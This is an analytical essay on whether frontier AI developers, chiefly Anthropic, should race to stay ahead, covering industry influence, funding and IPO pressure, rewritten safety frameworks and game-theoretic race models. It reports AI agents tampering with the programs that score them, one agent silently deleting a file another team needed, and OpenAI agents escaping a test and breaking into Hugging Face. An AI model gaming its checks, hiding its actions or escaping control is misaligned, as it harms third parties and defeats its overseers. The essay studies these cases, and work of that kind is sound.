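A company may also make a difference by influencing other developers' safety practices. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which competition for recruits pushes other companies to copy responsible practices. He stresses that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Customers and journalists sometimes reward good practices too, and other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's published risk analyses also help the public judge the whole industry.

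Karnofsky argues that a safety measure spreads if companies can adopt it without falling behind, so a frontier company can help by making such measures easier to adopt. He gives the example of filters that make models much harder to jailbreak. He compares this approach with campaigns for farm animals. Activists who wanted governments to ban factory farming made slow progress, while those who asked companies to buy only cage-free eggs soon won many pledges. He estimates that companies have kept about half of those pledges, or perhaps more. He thinks frontier companies can reduce the risk from AI, but that reaching a low level of risk would still require government policy.

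There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced other developers. It published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. More recently, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. Amodei says that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If Anthropic's example contributed to that recommendation, it influenced the industry through government as well as through competition for staff.

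Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that Amodei's competitors Altman, Musk and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed his September essay the day it came out. Public support is easy to give, however, and none of them had to delay a model to give it.

A company's influence can also lower standards. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it fails to control their risks. If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices because it is successful and respected, then weakening its commitments gives them an excuse to weaken theirs. Four developers have reversed their bans on military use, which suggests that companies also follow one another towards looser rules.

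Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies this strategy despite many mistakes, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He also grants that a company can have some influence without leading. A developer a few months behind the best American model might therefore have much of the influence and accelerate the field less. Amodei does not say how much influence that developer would lose, so his argument supports staying near the frontier better than it supports leading.

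### How much developers differ

Which developer is at the frontier matters mainly if developers behave differently, and a test by the security company Gray Swan suggests that they differ a great deal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each version of each scenario five times.

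OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from China's Zhipu and Moonshot were among the worst, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both American, cheated more often.

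On this measure, the effect of closing Anthropic would depend on where its customers went. Their agents would cheat about a fifth as often if they all moved to Astra, and about 12 times as often if they all moved to Grok 4.7. The results support the view that it matters which company is at the frontier, but not Anthropic's claim to be the best one. Cheating rates also differ widely within a company, since the gap between Google's two models is larger than the gap between Anthropic's and xAI's. Cheating is only one kind of unsafe behaviour, and a single test can't show whether OpenAI improved because of Anthropic's example, its own research or customers' complaints.

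The test is also poor evidence for the competition argument in particular, because the largest differences are between American companies. Those differences are mainly evidence about the danger from careless developers of any nationality.

### Why insiders join and leave

Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025. He thought helping to design Claude's character might be the most useful thing he could do. He also expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the latest models, share what it finds and support regulation with unusual credibility. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he added that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise do, and that the company may already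 have attracted too many of the people who work on AI safety.

Carlsmith's support was heavily qualified. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or higher and believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thought the benefits of AI did not justify building superintelligence with current knowledge, and the only possible justification he saw was that someone else would build it anyway. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if no one else did, and he wished he were more confident that the company would do so. He was also wary of any case for Anthropic that relied on the company doing the right thing at great commercial cost.

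Karnofsky rejects the idea that companies are trapped in a race that all of them would like to leave. He says too many developers do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He compares the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which nobody would call a failure to cooperate.

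Both men had financial reasons to favour Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to its president and has a large stake in its success through her. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, but acknowledged that they could bias him. Their arguments also have little to do with China. Carlsmith worries about authoritarian uses of AI, but he thought he was more worried than most of his new colleagues about humans losing control of it. The rivals in Karnofsky's argument are any developers who would race regardless.

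Jacob Coxon, who resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said that people at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Coxon called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He argued that anyone who tries to solve the safety problem at top speed should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better course.

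Coxon believed that an agreement between American developers had become more achievable since July, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. His disagreement with Karnofsky is therefore largely about whether competitors would accept a common limit. Staying may be the best that a worried researcher can do if they will race whatever happens, but if enough of them would accept a limit, the race continues partly because people believe "it's happening anyway".

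Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not leave. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

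Anthropic can probably replace Coxon as a researcher, so his departure may have slowed its work very little. But Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that the posts in which he explained his decision reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development. Glover warned that people who say their choice makes no difference tend to overlook side effects like these. A company that withdrew from the frontier and explained why would probably attract even more attention, but it could do so only once, and its competitors would still have their models.

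## Whether staying at the frontier requires commercial pressure

A frontier developer has to pay for chips with money from customers, investors or donors. The Need premise is that donations are not large enough, so the developer must keep customers and investors happy.

### From chips to shareholders

More capable models take more compute, and the cost grows too fast for any company to pay it out of savings. Investors will cover it for a while, but only if they expect revenue later.

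Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May, some of it from Gulf investors. The May round valued the company at $965 billion, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* remarked that Anthropic now had more money than it could spend. The company went public in November anyway. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion in total. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) compares the whole offering, $81.3 billion including shares sold by existing owners, with the $75 billion that xAI's parent, SpaceX, initially raised in June.

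Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised before the listing, with $131 billion still on hand in autumn, so Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money in five years. Customers now cover most of its running costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times that of a year earlier, and that the operating loss shrank to $693 million. Of the $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares and which grew more valuable as the company did.

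Investors' money matters mainly because Anthropic has promised to buy so much. Mowshowitz's $800 billion is the highest count of those promises. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the company's results. Even the lowest count exceeds six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A firm that builds a data centre for one tenant presumably wants evidence that the tenant has cash.

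These figures support the Need premise more strongly for customers than for public shareholders. Anthropic could not have operated at this scale without revenue, but it reached the frontier as a private company. OpenAI is still at the frontier without being publicly listed. It has put off its listing, probably until 2027 (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*).

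Anthropic also chose to sign these contracts. If it had ordered fewer chips, competitors would probably have taken them, but under export controls the competitors best placed to do so are American.

### What public shareholders add

Ordinary shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders. The company has five classes of common stock, and only one is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). But shareholders do set the share price. Anthropic is valued at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so buyers have already paid for years of rapid growth. Mowshowitz thought third-quarter revenue growth of 45% was "not good". The adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock pay and donated shares, fell from 19% to 11%. A listed company has to report results like these publicly every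 three months, whereas a private one can explain a weak quarter to a few dozen investors.

The filing also gave investors a plan to hold the company to. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of that plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic's safety framework calls for some of the strictest safeguards once AI can automate AI research. Shareholders who invested on the basis of that plan will have a reason to object if the company slows this research to make it safer.

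Listing on the stock market also has some safety benefits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Someone who bought shares after that warning has a weaker complaint when the company spends money on reducing those risks. Securities law also led Anthropic to disclose something outsiders would otherwise have struggled to learn. By its own estimate, customers whom it later caught breaking its usage policies brought in 5% to 7% of this year's revenue. That is around $2 billion of its roughly $33 billion in revenue over nine months, which gives a rough measure of what stricter enforcement might cost.

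Large customers may have more influence than shareholders. Nolan reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of all revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. If one of these companies disliked a safeguard, it could do more damage than thousands of small investors selling their shares.

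### What the corporate form can hold back

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains this corporate form using Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

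The public benefit corporation form therefore protects directors who want to turn money down, but it doesn't require them to. Anthropic's directors have wide leeway in how they measure the benefit to humanity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance the directors strike, so the people an unsafe model might hurt can't challenge it in court. A chip supplier can also enforce a contract against a public benefit corporation as it can against any other company.

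Anthropic's trust, which elects most of the board, is a stronger protection because its trustees have no financial stake. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. No listed public benefit corporation has faced that test at Anthropic's size. Earlier ones include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Axios warned in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. A company that raised $79 billion in one offering can afford some discount.

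### Other ways to pay

Donors have tried to fund frontier research before. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion, but it collected only about $130 million in donations and set up a for-profit arm in 2019. Anthropic now spends about 75 times the amount of those donations on computing in a quarter.

Existing plans for public funding are also too small. In 2023 an American government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national research resource that would give academics access to compute. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres. Epoch AI estimates that a single one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, which is more than the whole European fund.

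A government that treated AI as a military emergency could pay much more. The congressional commission that recommended a new Manhattan Project had this in mind, and Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take over AGI development before the end of the decade. Such an effort would be very expensive. The Apollo programme cost a little over $300 billion in today's money, and by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic alone has committed to spending more than twice that.

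The political drawbacks could be even greater. A state-led project would not need to please shareholders, but it would give the executive branch control of the most capable AI, and no company could refuse the government's demands. Anyone who supports the Stakes premise because American power is more restrained than Chinese power would give up one of those restraints. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed in 2023 that several democracies fund independent non-profit laboratories instead, partly to avoid this concentration of power. But splitting the money between laboratories would make it harder for any one of them to stay at the frontier.

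Investors can also accept limited rights. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and Anthropic's registration statement describes non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Such limits become harder to keep as investments grow. In 2025 SoftBank led a $40 billion round for OpenAI and could cut its contribution if the company did not restructure. That October, OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. Non-voting shares have lasted better, perhaps because a strategic partner can profit from its investment without a vote.

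A merger would let two developers share chips and stop racing each other. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. In November 2023, Reuters and other outlets reported that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic about a merger and that Amodei had declined. Competition authorities might block such a deal today, and the merged company would still have investors to satisfy.

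The cheapest alternative is to stay a few months behind. Zhipu, which had raised only about $2 billion, got within about six months of the frontier in June. Anthropic also held back once, when it trained the first Claude in 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude the following March.

A company that stays behind the frontier earns less revenue, because customers pay far more for the best models. It also depends on another company to lead, and if only the careful companies hold back, a careless one will lead. A company behind the frontier would miss some dangers that appear first in the newest models. But it would keep some of its influence, as Amodei concedes, and could still do much of the safety research that Anthropic's defenders value.

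### Clauses about competitors

Commercial pressure is most worrying if it makes developers less careful about how they build and release models. Safety frameworks were supposed to prevent this by committing developers to limits in advance, but several now contain clauses that relax a commitment if a competitor is less careful.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. By October 2024 the exception was broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Glover rejected the same excuse in the case of the bandits.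 Anthropic did promise that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's. In a later document on legal requirements, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

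These conditions are stricter than simply letting OpenAI match its competitors, and the public announcement would let outsiders object. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. According to The Decoder, an internal safety group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision. Being more protective than a reckless competitor is also a low standard. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make some tests for disinformation voluntary.

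Google DeepMind also made its framework conditional. In the February 2025 version, it recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI can use its clause only after a competitor releases something dangerous, whereas Google DeepMind could cite competitors that had merely failed to adopt similar safeguards.

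### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's original policy went further than most because it included a commitment to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next danger level before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026.

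Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". The total risk depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes one executive as saying, more bluntly, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

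Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security roughly strong enough to keep out well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states. For its own part, it promises ambitious security research, complete logs of internal AI development and better testing, but not that level of security. This omission is odd in a contest with China, because the Chinese government is one of the attackers most able to steal a model.

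An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to delay. The rules apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as needed until it can do so, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If competitors are close and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, it must match them or delay. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

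Neither duty to delay covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Uncertainty also makes a required delay less likely, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor before the second duty applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, a sentence it clarified in April. Its six-week training delay in November shows that it can delay without being obliged to.

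Later amendments strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. In April, Anthropic let its trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it narrowed one of the tests for a highly capable model. The company would no longer count the threshold as crossed if the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend will probably continue. The same amendment gave fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, and required the company to disclose when it had redacted the public version. Anthropic still listed the July version as current in early December.

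### Testing time and release dates

Frameworks show what developers reserve the right to do, but evidence of how developers behave comes mostly from journalists' sources. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference.

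The following April, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months. People who had worked on the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Its framework, revised that month, also provided for automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases. Faster tests are not necessarily worse, and a company that updates a model every few weeks can hardly spend six months testing each version. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that someone has already thought of, and longer human testing can find others.

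OpenAI has also brought releases forward. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025 he declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later, reportedly ahead of schedule. These episodes show that a competitor's launch can change OpenAI's timetable within days, but not that OpenAI skipped a test.

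### American competitors and Chinese ones

Chinese competition clearly explains one of these episodes, in which OpenAI brought releases forward after R1. Google was the competitor in December 2025 and probably in May 2024. Kreps thinks Chinese models could put more pressure on safeguards in future, because open models that answer almost anything may tempt American developers to loosen their own restrictions. This is plausible, but she raises it as a question about what companies will do.

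The framework clauses don't depend on China either. OpenAI's clause covers any frontier developer, and Anthropic names no country in its reasons for the rewrite or in its rules about competitors. Under those rules, one careless company is enough to remove the duty to match competitors or delay, and xAI, an American company, received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Anthropic would still have most of its stated reason for dropping the promise to pause if there were no Chinese developers.

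China may have a larger effect through American politics. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties judge every frontier developer's safety case. A law could require this of every American developer, but opponents often argue that such laws would help China. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

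The belief that America is in a race with China may therefore weaken safety practice more than competition from Chinese models does. A developer that has promoted this belief to win contracts or defeat regulation has helped create the pressure it now says it can't resist.

### What the revenue pays for

The companies reply that money and a place at the frontier also support safety work. Askell and Carlsmith make this case in Claude's constitution, and Anthropic's record gives it some support. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like those Anthropic pioneered have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A small laboratory with the same ideas might not have had that influence. But Anthropic published its first framework when its revenue was a tiny fraction of today's, so this example is stronger evidence for the value of a good model and a good idea than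 for the value of earning billions.

Some safety work needs a large budget. Testing the newest models for dangerous behaviour takes access to those models and a lot of compute, and better security against states is expensive. Commercial success can pay for this work, but it also adds to it, because more customers and more capable models create more ways for things to go wrong. The useful comparison, which total safety spending can't show, is between the safety work that an extra billion dollars of revenue pays for and the risk the company takes to earn it.

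Anthropic has also promised to give a public benefit fund 5% or more of its shares, and its founders will donate 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News. At the offering price, 5% of the company would be worth about $75 billion, far more than the budget of any public programme proposed for AI research. But the fund's value depends on the share price, so delaying a model could reduce the money for good causes as well as the returns to investors.

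## Whether a lead makes AI development safer

The Net safety premise is that pursuing a lead over China does not create more risk than it removes. Its supporters think a lead gives developers time to fix safety problems. A developer a year ahead, unlike one a week ahead, can spend six months repairing a dangerous model and still be first. Critics reply that a country gets a lead by racing, and that the race adds more danger than the lead removes.

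### A lead as spare time

Anthropic wants America and its allies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly because it expects that a close race would discourage prudent checks. Aschenbrenner made a similar case in 2024. Rendall and colleagues report that he thought "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since America could give up part of it to do extra work on alignment, which means making AI act as its developers intend.

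Whether such a lead is long enough depends on how much time the safety work needs. In his September essay, Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic hopes for a lead of the same length, so taking that time would use up all of it. Evaluators measured a shorter lead in 2026, about four to eight months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead America has.

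When a country uses its lead to slow down also matters. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much from them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list a similar point among the arguments for racing, that safety researchers need powerful models to study. This suggests that a country should build up its lead early and wait to slow down until models are more powerful. But by then the models will also be most valuable to customers and armies, so the country will give up more by slowing down than it would have earlier.

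### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that supports part of Anthropic's case. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

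A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't care which of them succeeds safely, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*, so its chance of a safe success is at best just under *s* − *D*. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

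*s* − *D* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can raise its safety as far as *D*/*e*, or to 1 if *D* is at least as large as *e*, before the second team has a reason to cut corners and overtake. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% |

A longer lead lowers the risk, as Anthropic says, but so does less enmity. With a lead of 0.4, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 triples the chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the risk as much as doubling the lead, because only the ratio between them matters.

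Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity towards the others. But in their calculation, the second team's enmity limits how careful the leader can be, because the second team decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. If America leads, its safety therefore depends on how much China dreads an American victory. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that American advocates give China good reason for dread. They cite Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he hoped that democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A developer that describes victory in these terms loses some of the safety it hoped to gain from a lead.

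The risk also depends on the number of teams. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 80% with four and 83% with five. A fifth frontier developer would thus add about three percentage points of risk just by taking part. To offset that, it would have to be more careful than the other developers or improve the other developers' practices.

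Knowing about rivals' progress also adds risk. With two teams and the same assumptions, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners than one that knows nothing. Public rankings and estimates of the gap with China may therefore increase the risk, although any agreement would be hard to negotiate without them.

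### Limits of the model

These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody knows how many months of real lead correspond to a *D* of 0.4. The model also assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, that followers can't learn from the leader, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real developers adjust to each other's launches, and a careless loser's model could also do a lot of damage, especially if anyone can download it.

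Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Some officials might come close to that preference. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they thought falling behind was worse.

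The model leaves out money, which is its most important omission for the competition argument. Its leader uses the whole lead for safety because extra speed brings no benefit once winning is certain. A real company can earn more revenue and please its investors by going faster than it needs to. A company that accepts more commercial pressure is therefore likely to use less of its lead for caution.

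*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to two states and allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing. Each state either pauses, with no risk, or races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the two are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough, both race. If one is well ahead, it may feel able to pause, while the other keeps racing because it sees a small chance of overtaking. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause.

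Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the pattern does not depend on the exact figure, and it shows that a lead alone can't guarantee safety, because the follower has to hold back too.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

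Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. Supporters of racing usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions for the sake of argument, then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

A lead in AI could provoke a war. If America were visibly close to a decisive advantage, China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres or chip factories first. Katzke and Futerman think America could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China still believed it could win. China would believe that only in a close race. So although a comfortable lead may make America less tempted to cut corners, it may also make China more tempted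 to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less certain about the attack, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over software research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were obviously improving itself very fast. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

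Another danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that only very rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage, since other countries could keep up with gradual progress. Rapid progress also leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI. A state that lost control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower would be in at least as much danger as its rival.

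Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how racing would undermine safety research in particular. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and finding such behaviour helps only if the developer can stop. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. AI could make up for some of this by doing safety research itself, but a race gives companies a reason to use it to improve capabilities instead.

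They add that technical work can't remove every risk. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still help a small group seize power or frighten a rival into war. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, and better models do little to speed these up.

The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is to American democracy. Rendall and colleagues share this fear, and add that the winners of a race would have built superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public input.

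This criticism most weakens the case for a lead made by people who expect AI to bring world domination. Someone who wants a lead for more modest reasons, such as better defences against hacking, can accept most of it. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But a lead of this kind prevents less harm, so it justifies fewer compromises. Frontier developers would also have to stay out of the dangerous part of the race, but Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to build its own successors across the industry, including at Anthropic.

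### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

If a race is so dangerous, both countries should want to avoid it. Whether they can depends on what each would do if it knew the other was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race anyway. Katzke and Futerman think the countries are actually in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

They illustrate this with scores. If both countries hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a country does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. That is why they think monitoring doesn't have to be perfect.

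The result depends heavily on the scores, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final scores make racing alone worth as much as joint restraint, and holding back is then never better than racing. If they lowered the score for racing alone from 3 to 2, a 50% chance that the other country would hold back would be enough to justify holding back. They take no stand on what a country should do if its rival is sure to race, because they think no rival is.

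*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, works out where one game turns into the other. Let *W* be the value of winning with a safe AI, *X* the harm of losing control, and *p* the chance that the winner loses control. If nobody builds the AI, everyone gets 0. Building it while the rival holds back is worth (1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *X*, which is more than 0 only when

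*p* < *W* / (*W* + *X*)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of losing control. A country would build the AI below that threshold whatever its rival did, but above it would prefer that neither side built it. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, so the prospect of Chinese rule, however frightening, is no reason to build superintelligence if China is willing to stop. That prospect does make a country more afraid of being the only one to stop, because even above the threshold each side would rather build the AI than let the other build it alone.

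Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by this formula they should prefer a joint halt unless they think the prize is unusually large. Karnofsky replies that many developers don't share their fears and would race regardless. One such developer is enough to prevent a joint halt. If one side puts the risk at 2%, it will build whatever the other side does, and the other side, knowing this, will build too.

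Karnofsky was talking about companies, which a government can force to stop. The reply is more serious if it applies to governments. The evidence about China is mixed but does not suggest that its leaders are set on racing regardless of the risks, and Xi Jinping mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in a recent speech. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration has announced the goal of "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

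### Who decides how to spend a lead

In the race model, the team with the lead also decides how to use it. In reality, America has the lead over China, but individual companies decide how long to test their models. When OpenAI picks a launch date, its main rival is usually Google or Anthropic. OpenAI hurried its tests of GPT-4o despite America's lead over China.

Export controls could double that lead without giving any American company more time, because its closest competitors would be no further behind. The lead provides usable time only if one company is far ahead of everyone, if the companies agree to slow down together, or if a law makes them slow down. The Net safety premise therefore supports common rules for American developers better than it supports any one developer's efforts to stay ahead.

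Companies sometimes slow down alone. Anthropic held back the first Claude, but only until a few months after ChatGPT appeared. With its 2026 pacing proposals, Anthropic is trying to make caution depend less on what one company can afford.

### Amodei's pacing plan

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

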